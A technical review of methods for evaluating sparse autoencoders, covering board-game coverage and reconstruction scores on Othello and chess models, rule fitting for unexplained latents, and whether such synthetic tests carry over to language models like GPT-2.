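The 2024 count of Othello squares with their own latent left out latents that represent several squares at once. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced two scores for a whole dictionary. Coverage measures how well single latents match known facts about the board. Board reconstruction measures how much of the board a tester can rebuild from all the latents together. The team trained more than 500 SAEs on an Othello model and more than 500 on a chess model.

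### The models and the list of facts

The Othello model is the original Othello-GPT. The chess model has the same architecture and was trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. It reads each game as text, one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), and 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal. The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 latents and were trained on 300 million activations from the residual stream after the sixth layer.

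The team wrote code to check three groups of board state properties:

- 768 chess facts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares
- 128 Othello facts, "mine" or "yours" for each square
- chess strategy facts, such as whether there is a pin, a fork or an available en passant capture, and which squares the opponent threatens

There are no strategy facts for Othello because that model learned from random games.

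The team scored positions only when white was about to move, which in the chess text is at the full stop after each move number. Both models represent pieces as "mine" or "yours", so scoring on both players' turns would mean switching the labels with every move. The board is also not clearly defined partway through a move such as "Nf3".

The scores leave out empty squares and chess pieces that are still on their starting squares. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so a token's position in the text is enough to predict much of the board. An SAE on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, got a reconstruction score of 0.01 under this rule and 0.52 without it.

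Under this rule, 48 of the 768 chess facts can never be true, because pawns never stand on the first or last rank and a pawn on its own second rank hasn't moved. A tester should drop these facts from the average, since no latent can score above zero on them.

### Coverage

To calculate coverage, a tester treats every latent as a yes-or-no detector:

1. Find each latent's maximum activation on a large sample. The team used 256,000 tokens.
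2. Choose a fraction t and count a latent as on when its activation is above t times its maximum.
3. For each fact, calculate the F1 score of every latent and keep the best one.
4. Average these best scores over all the facts.
5. Repeat for t = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and report the highest average.

As a formula, with G as the list of facts:

coverage = max over t of (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ F1(latent i at t, fact g)

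The best t was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The formula printed in the paper allows a different t for each fact, which can only raise the score. Testers should therefore state which version they used.

### Board reconstruction

Board reconstruction uses one set of games to label the latents and another to test the labels:

1. On 1,000 games, label each latent with every fact that is true on at least 95% of the positions where the latent is on.
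2. On 1,000 new games, mark a fact as true whenever any latent with that label is on, and mark all other facts as false.
3. Calculate the F1 score between the rebuilt board and the real one, and average it over the positions.

A latent can have several labels. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post by the paper's first author, describes one such chess latent. Of the positions where it was on, 98% had a white knight on f3 and 79% had a black bishop on g4. With the threshold raised to half the latent's maximum activation, the share with the bishop rose to 98%, so at that threshold the latent gets both labels.

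To see how such a latent affects the two scores, suppose that out of 1,000 positions, 400 have a knight on f3, 250 have a pawn on e4, and 100 have both. One latent is on in exactly those 100 positions.

| Fact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight on f3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Pawn on e4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

These are poor scores for coverage. Even a latent that was always on would score higher for the knight, with an F1 of 0.57. But whenever the pair latent is on, it places two pieces correctly. If we add three more latents that combine the knight with other pieces, and each covers a different 100 of the remaining 300 positions, coverage doesn't change, because the best single latent for the knight still has an F1 of 0.40. Together, though, the four latents place the knight correctly in all 400 positions, so its F1 in the reconstruction is 1.

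### What the dictionaries scored

The table gives the best scores that the team found for the positions of pieces and discs.

| Score | SAE, network with random weights | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

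Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between coverage and reconstruction to latents that represent combinations of pieces, as in the example above. The way the two scores are averaged probably adds to it. Coverage gives every fact equal weight, so a black queen on h7 counts as much as a white knight on f3. Reconstruction is scored position by position, so facts that are rarely true hardly affect it. A dictionary with clean latents for common facts could still have low coverage because it has none for rare ones. Reporting each fact's best F1 next to its frequency would show whether low coverage comes mainly from rare facts.

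The Othello coverage is probably higher than the published figures, because Cao and colleagues found that the scoring code caps it at 0.667. If those figures came from the same code, the average over the 128 facts is 0.78 for the trained network and about 0.41 for the random one. An always-active latent would also get about 0.4, so the SAE on the random network had probably learned nothing about individual squares. The probe's 0.99 is above the cap, so it must have been averaged differently.

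The chess figures are also uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives the best scores for piece positions as 0.41 and 0.67 instead of 0.48 and 0.85, with no explanation for the difference.

### Facts that are easy to guess

Some facts are predictable without any knowledge of the board. For example, the player to move usually has a queen early in the game and often doesn't later. An SAE on the random chess network had a coverage of 0.93 for whether that player has a queen, compared with 0.96 for an SAE on the trained network.

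Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests reading such scores relative to a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share of the possible gain = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The formula works for the chess strategy facts if the SAE on the random network serves as the floor and the linear probe as the ceiling.

| Fact | SAE coverage, random network | SAE coverage, trained network | Linear probe | Share of the possible gain |
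|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| En passant is available | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 93% |
| Player can fork major pieces | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 51% |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 31% |
| A piece is pinned | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 19% |
| Player can give check | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 5% |

Almost all of the dictionary's 0.54 score on "can give check" comes from how often it is true, so the higher raw score doesn't show that the dictionary represents it better than forks. The probe also does badly on pins and forks, so the network may not represent them linearly.

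A random network isn't always a good floor. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, which comes just before the next move number, so a latent could get the perfect score for check by responding to a single character. A floor based on the text, as Garg proposes, would be close to 1 here.

### What width and p-annealing changed

Researchers usually compare SAEs by their L0 and by loss recovered, which is how much of the network's ability to predict the next token remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well by these measures, but the wider ones had better coverage and board reconstruction. Some of this gain could be automatic, because coverage takes the best latent for each fact and a wider dictionary has more candidates. Scoring wide and narrow SAEs on the random network would show how much of the gain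 is automatic.

The team used the scores to test a new training method, p-annealing. An ordinary L1 penalty adds up the latents' activations. The new method instead uses

λ Σ zⱼᵖ

where zⱼ is the activation of latent j. Training starts with p = 1, the L1 penalty, and after 10,000 steps p falls steadily to 0.2. As p approaches zero, each active latent costs about the same however strong it is, so the penalty gets closer to L0. In early experiments, training that started with a low p tended to get stuck in poor solutions. The method also keeps adjusting λ so that the overall strength of the penalty stays roughly constant as p changes.

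The main benefit of p-annealing is less shrinkage. In the earlier example of a single latent reconstructing the number 2, the L1 penalty lowered its activation to 1.5. With p-annealing, it would end up at about 1.9. But the method doesn't remove the incentive to merge features. For the red triangle, the penalty for two separate latents is 2 at any p, while the penalty for the pair latent is 1.41 at p = 1 and 1.07 at p = 0.2.

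The team compared p-annealing with Gated SAEs, another remedy for shrinkage. A Gated SAE calculates separately whether a latent is on and how strongly, which takes 50% more computation per input. Standard SAEs with p-annealing had about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, and both beat the plain L1 version, but Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for language-model SAEs, later found a similar trade-off on Gemma-2-2B, where p-annealing led to less feature absorption but also lower loss recovered.

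### Weak points of the two scores

Researchers chose the list of facts about the board, and latents for anything else don't count toward the scores. Nobody knows how high coverage should be, because a dictionary that matched the network perfectly might not have one latent per piece and square.

The 95% precision threshold is arbitrary, as the post acknowledges, and can be both too strict and too lenient. A latent with a precision of 0.94 gets no label, which is one reason "can give check" has a coverage of 0.54 but a reconstruction score of only 0.27. But errors add up when many latents share a label. Suppose five latents are all on in the same 95 positions where a fact is true, and each is also on in a different five positions where the fact is false. Each latent has a precision of 0.95, but together they mark the fact as true in 95 positions where it is true and 25 where it is false, so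 their combined precision is 0.79.

A latent that is rarely on can also get a label by chance. Cao and colleagues require at least 10 positions, but pieces often stay put for many moves, so all 10 could come from one game. Requiring positions from several games would be safer.

The main results come from one layer. The post also tests the other layers and reports that SAE scores rise and fall across layers much as probe scores do. But the SAEs for the other layers reused the settings from layer 6, and on layer 3 of the chess model fewer than 100 latents remained active after training.

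Scoring only white's turns hides another ambiguity. One chess latent activated for a knight on e7 when white was to move and for a knight on e2 when black was to move. It seems to track an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. On white's turns alone, it looks the same as a latent for a black knight on e7.

### Later comparisons on the chess model

Bussmann and colleagues used both scores to compare their Matryoshka SAEs with four other types on the chess model, and found no clear differences. Every type did best at an L0 below about 150. Above that, Matryoshka did slightly worse than the rest, perhaps because 150 active latents is a lot for a 512-dimensional space. SAE types can therefore get similar scores here even when they differ clearly on other benchmarks.

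The same procedure works on a network's own neurons, without an SAE. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained chess models and scored the neurons in layer 6. An ordinary network had a coverage of 0.36 and a reconstruction score of 0.61. A mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through two of eight smaller networks, reached 0.42 and 0.73. Switching its neurons to ReLU, so that most were off at any time, left coverage at 0.42 but raised reconstruction to 0.83.

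Yang and colleagues also found that an ordinary network with a hidden layer four times as wide had a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE with 4,096 latents on the narrower network. The two setups had about the same total number of parameters. Coverage well above the random baseline therefore doesn't show that an SAE was needed to find the facts.

### Eight types of SAE on Othello-GPT

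Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on Othello-GPT, five released by Karvonen and colleagues and three of their own. With each type's default settings, L0 ranged from 33 to 1,808, which would have made the comparison meaningless. The team therefore picked the version of each type with an L0 closest to 219, which narrowed the range to between 184 and 260. Differences in sparsity are thus unlikely to explain the range of reconstruction scores mentioned earlier, from 0.46 to 0.94.

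The team then tested whether the dictionaries help to detect illegal moves. They took computer-generated games of random legal moves and replaced one move in each with an illegal one, such as a move to an occupied square or one that traps no discs. Their detector needs no labelled examples of illegal moves:

1. Measure how far the activation vector moves from one turn to the next.
2. Compare this step with the average for legal games at the same move number.
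3. Score each move by how much shorter the steps become, comparing the four steps from that move onwards with the four before it.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.68 on the network's raw activations. It did better on moves that trap no discs (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60). When the team measured the steps between latent activations instead, several SAE types scored higher than the raw activations, and the Gated SAE did best at about 0.75. As a control, the team ran the detector on pairs of legal moves, which it could not tell apart.

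The SAEs' advantage is modest. A linear probe trained with labels reached 0.94, so the activations contain much more information about legality than the detector uses. The team also chose the best of eight types using the same 500 games on which it reports results, so 0.75 is probably slightly too high. The detector combines all 8,192 latents into one distance, so the improvement doesn't show that any single latent represents legality. The improvement may come from the way a Gated SAE rescales the activations or filters out small changes.

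## Judging latents that match no known feature

Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 8,192 latents, but their list had 128 Othello facts. At most 128 latents can be the best match for a fact, so the list leaves most of the dictionary unexplained.

An unmatched latent has five possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| A feature nobody listed | A rook attacks a queen, wherever the two pieces stand | A short rule fits once the tester adds the right fact |
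| A combination of listed features | Knight on f3 and bishop on g4 | A short rule made of listed facts fits |
| A fragment of one feature | Knight on f3, but only in some positions | The feature is present whenever the latent fires, but the latent misses most of its cases |
| A surface fact about the input | The latest character is a full stop | The latest tokens or the move number predict the latent |
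| An artefact of the dictionary's training | Unrelated features mixed by too low an L0 | No short rule fits, and other runs rarely contain the latent |

These explanations can overlap. A latent for a line of discs is a combination of squares, but it may also be an artefact of the sparsity penalty or a pattern that the network uses. People dispute whether squares are the right list of features because of this last possibility.

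A tester can work through five steps:

1. Check whether the latest tokens or the move number predict the latent's firings.
2. Extend the list with combinations of facts, and fit a short rule to the firings in one set of games.
3. Score the rule on other games, and fit rules to controls that shouldn't have a good one.
4. Change the latent's activation and check whether the predictions change as the rule implies.
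5. Look for the latent in a second training run and in a dictionary for an untrained network.

### Surface facts

Karvonen and colleagues noticed that many of their latents reflected surface properties such as particular tokens. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a retitled version of their study of random networks, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured this with entropy, which is low if a latent's activation is concentrated on a few tokens. Entropy rose with depth in trained language models but stayed low in randomised ones.

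Low entropy is a good sign of a token latent, but a latent with high entropy may still track some other surface fact. For example, a latent for the last move of a game can fire on many different tokens. The network may also need some surface facts, such as which square a player has just used.

### Fitting a rule

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for rules that describe neurons in an image classifier. They built the rules by combining labelled concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They scored each rule by dividing the area where the rule was true and the neuron was strongly active by the area where at least one of these held. The average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for rules with up to ten. In a random sample of 128 neurons, 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

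Mu and Andreas found a neuron whose best-fitting rule was "cradle OR bus OR fire escape", and concluded that it detected vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for. An unlisted feature can therefore show up as a strange combination of listed ones. A tester can check for this by labeling the suspected feature and seeing whether it fits the latent better than the combination does.

The rules covered only the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out that this leaves the rest of the neuron's behaviour unexplained. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, they fit separate rules to several ranges of activation.

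Singh and colleagues used decision trees for their Othello neurons. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is d3 mine?", in which each sequence of answers leads to a prediction. Their trees had at most four questions in a row, and each complete sequence of answers had to cover at least 50 positions. Each sequence that leads to a high predicted activation is an AND of up to four conditions, and the neuron's full rule is an OR of these sequences. A neuron that activates only when five conditions hold may therefore get a poor rule.

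They also compared the facts in each rule with the facts that the neuron's input weights pick up, according to linear probes. This check is useful because fitting the tree doesn't involve those weights. A tester could do the same with a latent's encoder vector.

The search can fail to find a good rule even when one exists. A tree adds one question at a time, so it can miss a rule in which no single fact is informative. For example, the colour of an Othello disc depends on ownership and turn together, and if both are evenly split, neither predicts the colour by itself. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) similarly points out that the search method Mu and Andreas used doesn't guarantee the best formula.

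### Rules for latents in 6 by 6 Othello

The most extensive use of this method on dictionaries is Zhang's (2026) UCLA master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on random games on a 6 by 6 board, and 99.62% of its top predictions were legal. Zhang then trained two JumpReLU dictionaries for each layer, each with 8,192 latents: an SAE on the residual stream and a transcoder, which predicts the output of the layer's MLP from its input.

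Zhang wrote roughly 700 yes-or-no facts for the trees to use. They cover the contents of each square, the latest flips and their directions, up to six previous moves, the number of legal moves and the phase of the game. For each latent, Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99 on validation data. If no tree reached 0.99, Zhang kept the best tree of up to ten levels.

The table gives the share of analysed latents whose trees passed two thresholds.

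| Layer | Transcoder, F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.90 | SAE, F1 > 0.99 | SAE, F1 > 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 85% | 35.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 76% | 28.2% | 61% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 68% | 20.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 49% | 15.4% | 64% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 58% | 10.2% | 59% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 71% | 6.8% | 43% |

Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple facts and later layers hold complex ones. But the steady decline appears only at the stricter threshold. At the looser threshold of 0.90, the transcoder's share rises again after layer 3, and the SAE's is highest in the middle layers. The trees for later layers are also harder to read. In layer 4, 74% of the transcoder latents that Zhang counts as interpretable need trees with five to ten levels.

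The percentages also leave out latents with fewer than three examples of being on or off. In the layer-0 transcoder, 543 latents fired at least sometimes, but Zhang analysed only 258 of them.

Many of the clearest rules have the form "nobody has played on square 8". This means that square 8 is empty, which is on the usual list of board facts. It is also a surface fact about which tokens have appeared, and the latent's firings can't show which description is better. Another latent's rule was that all four corners and three edges were full, but it fired only at the end of the game, so "the game is nearly over" might fit equally well. To choose between two such rules, a tester needs positions where only one of them holds.

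High legal-move accuracy doesn't show that the unexplained latents reflect the network itself and not faulty training. Zhang argues that it does, because accuracy stayed at 99.3% or higher with any of the dictionaries in place. But on planted data, dictionaries can reconstruct activations well with the wrong latents, and Zhang's training rewarded only correct predictions and sparsity, without a reconstruction term.

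### Missing facts or a weak classifier

A low F1 can mean that the list lacks the right fact, or that the tree is too simple to combine the listed facts. To separate these causes, Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine the votes of 100 trees.

| Tree above 0.9? | Forest above 0.9? | Zhang's interpretation | Transcoders | SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Simple | 70.9% | 70.3% |
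| No | Yes | Complex but explainable | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| No | No | Missing facts | 13.1% | 20.0% |

In the remaining 2% to 3% of cases, only the single tree passed, usually because the forest had overfitted a small number of examples.

When only the forest passes, the list probably contains the necessary facts. When both classifiers fail, the evidence is weaker than Zhang's label suggests, because an artefact that mixes unrelated features or a latent with too few examples could also make both fail. To show that a fact is missing, the tester has to find it and show that adding it to the list raises the score on new games. Move legality is a good candidate in Othello, since Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones.

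The SAE figures also conflict with the table of F1 scores by layer. Across all six layers, single trees scored above 0.90 for only 50% of SAE latents, so 70% can't be "simple" if the data and scoring were the same. The thesis doesn't explain the difference, and the share of unexplained latents may be higher than 20%.

### How to avoid rules that fit anything

With 700 facts and trees of up to ten levels, some rule will fit almost any small set of examples. Suppose a latent's firings are unrelated to the board, and the tester has three positions where it is on and three where it is off. If a fact is true half the time, there is a 1 in 32 chance that it or its negation separates the two groups perfectly. About 22 of 700 independent facts would do so.

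Held-out data exposes most of these accidents, but the tester should hold out whole games, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical. One of Zhang's latents stayed on for 26 moves in a row. If the tester uses the held-out score to choose the depth of the tree, as Zhang did, they need a third set of games for the final score.

The held-out data should also contain positions with the latent on and off in their natural proportions. Zhang sampled roughly equal numbers of each. A rule that is right 99% of the time in both groups has an F1 of 0.99 when the groups are equal. If the latent is on in only 1% of positions, half of the rule's positive predictions are wrong and its F1 is 0.66. An average latent in the layer-3 transcoder fires on about 1.4% of positions, so Zhang's scores may be much too high if the validation data was balanced too. *A Geometric View for Understanding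 Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that samples with fixed group sizes favour broad rules, and scores its rules for letters on the whole test vocabulary instead.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether scores can detect rules that are too broad or too narrow. The researchers took the correct labels for a unit and either removed half of the positives or added the same number again at random. A usable score should fall in both cases. Five of the 18 scores passed, including F1 and correlation. Scores computed only on inputs where the unit is active couldn't detect overly broad rules, and neither could correlation computed on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs.

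Limiting rule length also helps. The tester can report held-out F1 for rules with one condition, two conditions and so on, and stop when another condition barely raises the score. It is safer to choose the limit before seeing the scores.

Even a short rule needs a baseline, and three controls provide different ones:

- **Shuffled labels.** Pair the latent's firings in one game with the boards from another, at the same move numbers. Any F1 above chance then comes from the timing of the firings and not from the position.
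- **Random latents.** Choose random directions in the activation space, and set thresholds so that they fire as often as the real latents. If rules fit them equally well, a good fit doesn't show that the dictionary found anything special.
- **An untrained network.** Train a dictionary on it and fit rules in the same way. Rules that score equally well there probably describe the input.

The controls need the same tuning as the real latents. *XNNTab* (2025), which fits rules to the latents of a network for tabular data, found that no single activation threshold produced a rule for every latent, so it uses the threshold that produces rules for the most latents. Choosing the threshold this way would also produce more rules for random latents. Zhang reports none of the three controls, so it's unclear how much of the F1 score comes from the flexibility of the trees.

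### Changing the latent

A rule describes when a latent fires, but testing whether its activation affects the model's predictions requires an intervention. Zhang ran six interventions, all on a single game. In one, the latest move was on square 32, and Zhang swapped the activations of the layer-0 latents for "the move is 32" and "the move is 18". The probability of moves that were legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. This result strongly supports the names of these two latents, though they were among the easiest to explain.

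A lack of effect is harder to interpret. When Zhang switched off nine layer-4 latents for an opponent's disc on square 8, the probability of a move that would be legal without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. The same intervention in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, perhaps because other latents or later layers compensated.

A tester can still measure whether a latent with no rule matters. Zhang removed the least active latents until accuracy began to fall. The layer-5 transcoder needed 800 latents. Only two of these had a rule with an F1 above 0.99, although 494 had one above 0.90, so latents without a near-perfect rule can't all be useless. But this test can miss rare latents that matter in a few positions without affecting average accuracy.

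The intervention also needs a matched control. Singh and colleagues, for example, compared two patterns that make the same move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, switching off the neurons for one pattern cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern and 0.8% of positions with the other pattern. The effect was specific to the pattern, but in most positions the network still had other ways to predict the move.

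Two units can also fire under the same rule and have different effects. Of the four neurons that best matched "g2 has just flipped", two wrote the new owner of g2 into the residual stream and two did something else related to g2. The tester should therefore check the decoder vectors of latents that share a rule before treating them as duplicates.

### Repeating the training

An artefact of one training run probably won't appear in a second, but many latents that people can interpret don't recur either. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M from different starting points. Any two shared about 42% of their latents, and about 35% of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had high-scoring descriptions, so a latent's absence from other runs doesn't prove that it is an artefact.

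A match doesn't prove that a latent represents a feature either, as the red triangle example showed. Comparing the latents' rules and firings, as well as their decoder vectors, would show whether another run learned the same property in a slightly different direction.

### Latents for plans in chess

Latents from chess engines are harder to judge because a latent might represent a plan that can't be described by listing squares. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained SAEs on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Each input combined a starting position with one reached later by a good or a bad line of play. The training encouraged one group of latents to represent what the two lines shared and another to represent how they differed.

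If the second group captured good plans, a linear probe should be able to tell good lines from bad ones with it. The probe's F1 was only 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the first group. Some latents had also overfitted particular lines, which made them more like look-up tables than general ideas. Poupart picked the examples of latents for piece safety and rook threats by hand, so they don't show how common such latents are.

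In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on a newer version of Leela and wrote a rule for each latent they named. The rule for an opponent's knight had perfect precision and recall. For a check that forces the loss of a rook or queen, precision was 71.5% and recall 11.6%. A latent for the destination of the engine's preferred move had 99.2% precision and 78.7% recall, but it represents the next move and not necessarily a longer plan.

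Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to rules that are too coarse and to features split among several latents. If a feature is split, other latents should fire on the cases the first one misses. If the rule is too coarse, a narrower rule should raise recall on new positions without lowering precision.

Three chess players also rated the latents without knowing which method had produced them. They gave the transcoder latents 4.15 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 2.05 for the engine's neurons. This suggests that the latents respond to recognisable patterns, but it doesn't show whether the researchers named them correctly.

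*Chessformer* (2026) avoids hand-picking by showing the first 20 latents from each layer of a transcoder on a chess model, which is close to a random sample because the order of latents is arbitrary. Many corresponded to tactics such as forks and pins. Others made sense only when the researchers looked at which square the latent was active on, so a latent that seems meaningless when judged by whole positions may still have a simple explanation.

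## Whether the results carry over to language models

People use tests with known features to conclude that a method will fail on a language model if it fails the test, and that the method with the best score will also work best on a language model. These two conclusions need different evidence.

### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that can't find features when they are linear by construction is unlikely to find them in a language model, where they may not be linear.

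The argument works only if the synthetic data is no harder than a language model in other respects. Sometimes it is harder, and an SAE could then fail on it but still work on text. By the rough estimate from compressed sensing, 3,200 features in 100 dimensions leave much less room for error than Gemma-2-2B does. On an Othello board, a third of the board features are active in every position.

Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that a more realistic setting "would only increase the difficulty", because three of their four SAE types failed on simple data with independent features. Their own results on SynthSAEBench, which has correlations and trees, suggest the opposite. For example, the JumpReLU SAE did much better there than on the simple data with 3,200 features, though SynthSAEBench also has far more dimensions.

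A testbed can also lack something that the method relies on. Matryoshka SAEs are meant for hierarchical features, and the 3,200 features have no hierarchy, so their failure on this testbed is weak evidence of how they perform on text.

A failure is more informative if we know its cause and can check whether the same cause is present in a language model. Absorption, for example, needs only a sparsity penalty or limit and one feature that implies another. Text has many such pairs, so we should expect absorption in language models even if the synthetic data has the wrong number of features or dimensions.

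Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use their results to answer the objection that SAEs do badly on language models because the features there aren't linear. Their SAEs fell short even though every feature was linear, so they conclude that the bottleneck is SAE design and training. The results show that problems with design and training are enough to cause failures, but nonlinear features could still cause further failures in language models.

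One way to tell the two apart would be to change an SAE so that it does better on synthetic data, then check whether the same change helps on a language model. Claude's modified SAE came close to providing this test, but its results on language models were too unclear to settle the question.

### Failures that appear in both places

Researchers have looked in language models for three of the failures they can produce with planted features. The evidence is more direct for some of these failures than for others.

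| Failure | With planted features | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | The general feature's latent stays off when a specific feature is active | A latent for words starting with S can stay off for "short" |
| Mixing of correlated features | A narrow dictionary puts two features in one latent | Existing latents change when researchers add new ones |
| L0 too low | Nearly every latent contains parts of other features | The L0 with the least similar latents roughly matches the L0 with the best sparse probing |

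Absorption has the best evidence of carrying over to language models. It is easy to check whether a word starts with S, so a tester can see exactly where the latent for such words should have fired. The test requires only one known property that the model represents, not a full list of its features.

The evidence for mixing is less direct. The existing latents changed as researchers expected from the planted-feature experiments, but nobody could check whether they had moved closer to true features.

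The evidence on L0 is even weaker because it relies on agreement between two indirect measures. Sparse probing performance could peak at a particular L0 for reasons unrelated to mixing.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to two further similarities between SynthSAEBench and language models. In both, linear probes detect features better than SAE latents do, and a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision. We can learn little about the features from the second similarity, because almost any detector catches more true cases and raises more false alarms when it fires more often.

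### Rankings that agree and disagree

A shared failure doesn't imply that SAE types will rank in the same order. Here the record is mixed.

| SAE type | With known features | On language models |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best MCC and F1 on SynthSAEBench, but last in Korznikov and colleagues' run of it | Good benchmark scores despite poor reconstruction |
| Matching pursuit | Best reconstruction, poor MCC and F1 | Good reconstruction, poor benchmark scores |
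| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Nearly equal on SynthSAEBench | Both among the best |
| TopK | Best in both of Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests | Little better than versions with partly random weights |
| SpaDE | Perfect F1 on some planted clusters | Much worse reconstruction than other types on Llama 3.1 8B |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the agreement in the first three rows as evidence that performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to language models. But the language-model results came first, so the benchmark reproduced them rather than predicting them. A stronger test would be to rank new SAE types on SynthSAEBench, publish the ranking, and only then train those SAEs on a language model.

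In the Matryoshka row, two teams also got opposite rankings from the same synthetic data. A ranking that depends on the training code, width or score can't reliably predict anything about language models, however realistic the data is.

### A language task with known attributes

GPT-2 Small can complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that its attention heads detect the repeated name, John, and copy the other one. Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that the model should predict (the indirect object), the repeated name (the subject), and which of them comes first.

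Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this task to compare SAEs with a dictionary built from labels. The direction for an attribute value is a difference between averages:

u(object = Mary) = average activation when the object is Mary − average activation over all sentences

Adding three such directions to the overall average approximates the activation for any sentence:

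activation ≈ overall average + u(object = Mary) + u(subject = John) + u(object comes first)

To change Mary to Mike, the team subtracted Mary's direction and added Mike's. They compared the model's prediction with the one it made when they inserted activations from a sentence that contained Mike. In an earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported that the two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time for every attribute and group of attention heads they tested. Simple averages work here because the three attributes are independent in the dataset. For correlated attributes, the team recommends fitting the directions by regression.

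This supervised dictionary is a benchmark for the SAEs, which don't need to have the same units. For each edit, the team searched for up to two latents whose removal or addition would bring the activation closest to the one for the altered sentence. The latents didn't need to match an attribute, and the search could choose different ones for each sentence.

A dictionary could pass this test without representing the names separately. If it had one latent for every combination of the two names and their order, swapping a single latent would change Mary to Mike, but it would also replace the rest of the reconstruction. The team therefore measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

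L1 SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. This agrees with the board-game results, where Gated SAEs had better coverage than plain L1 SAEs. The Gated and TopK results also changed the paper's conclusion, since the 2024 version had tested only L1 SAEs and found that they fell short.

However, the successful SAEs were trained only on sentences of this kind, and the TopK SAEs used three active latents, matching the number of attributes. L1 SAEs trained on general web text did worse than those trained on the task. In the 2024 version, a noticeable effect often required changing 32 or more of their latents, and they performed about as well as task-trained SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values.

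A smaller experiment suggests that a better type of SAE doesn't fully solve this. Makelov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on general data for a small model that writes children's stories, then tried to change which animal or sport the model predicted next. Changing up to eight latents had less effect than using the supervised directions. The model and task were also different, so general training data may not be the only reason for the weaker effect.

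### From a language model back to a toy model

Makelov and colleagues also found two failures in GPT-2's SAEs and then reproduced them with artificial data.

In **feature occlusion**, an SAE learns the stronger of two attributes and mostly misses the weaker one. In one example, an attention head represented both the object's name and the subject's name, and the model used both. Across many settings, SAEs found a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85% of the object names but no more than 10% of the subject names, although the directions for object names were only slightly longer.

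The team then weakened the object names in the real activations. The more they weakened them, the more subject names the SAEs found. A toy model with random directions of the same lengths produced a similar pattern. This is unusually good evidence that the toy result carries over to the language model, because the team both reproduced the failure in the toy model and changed its suspected cause inside the language model.

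In **feature over-splitting**, an SAE uses many latents for a feature with only two values. SAEs often used ten or more latents for the order of the two names, each with no clear meaning and active on a small group of sentences. In the toy version, the data came from two round clusters. A wide SAE with suitably random weights had a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cluster, for any L1 penalty and even with unlimited data.

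Makelov and colleagues don't think over-splitting is necessarily a mistake, because the sparsest description of the activations may not include the order of the names. The toy model shows that splitting can lower the loss, but it can't show which units GPT-2 uses.

### Checking benchmarks against planted features

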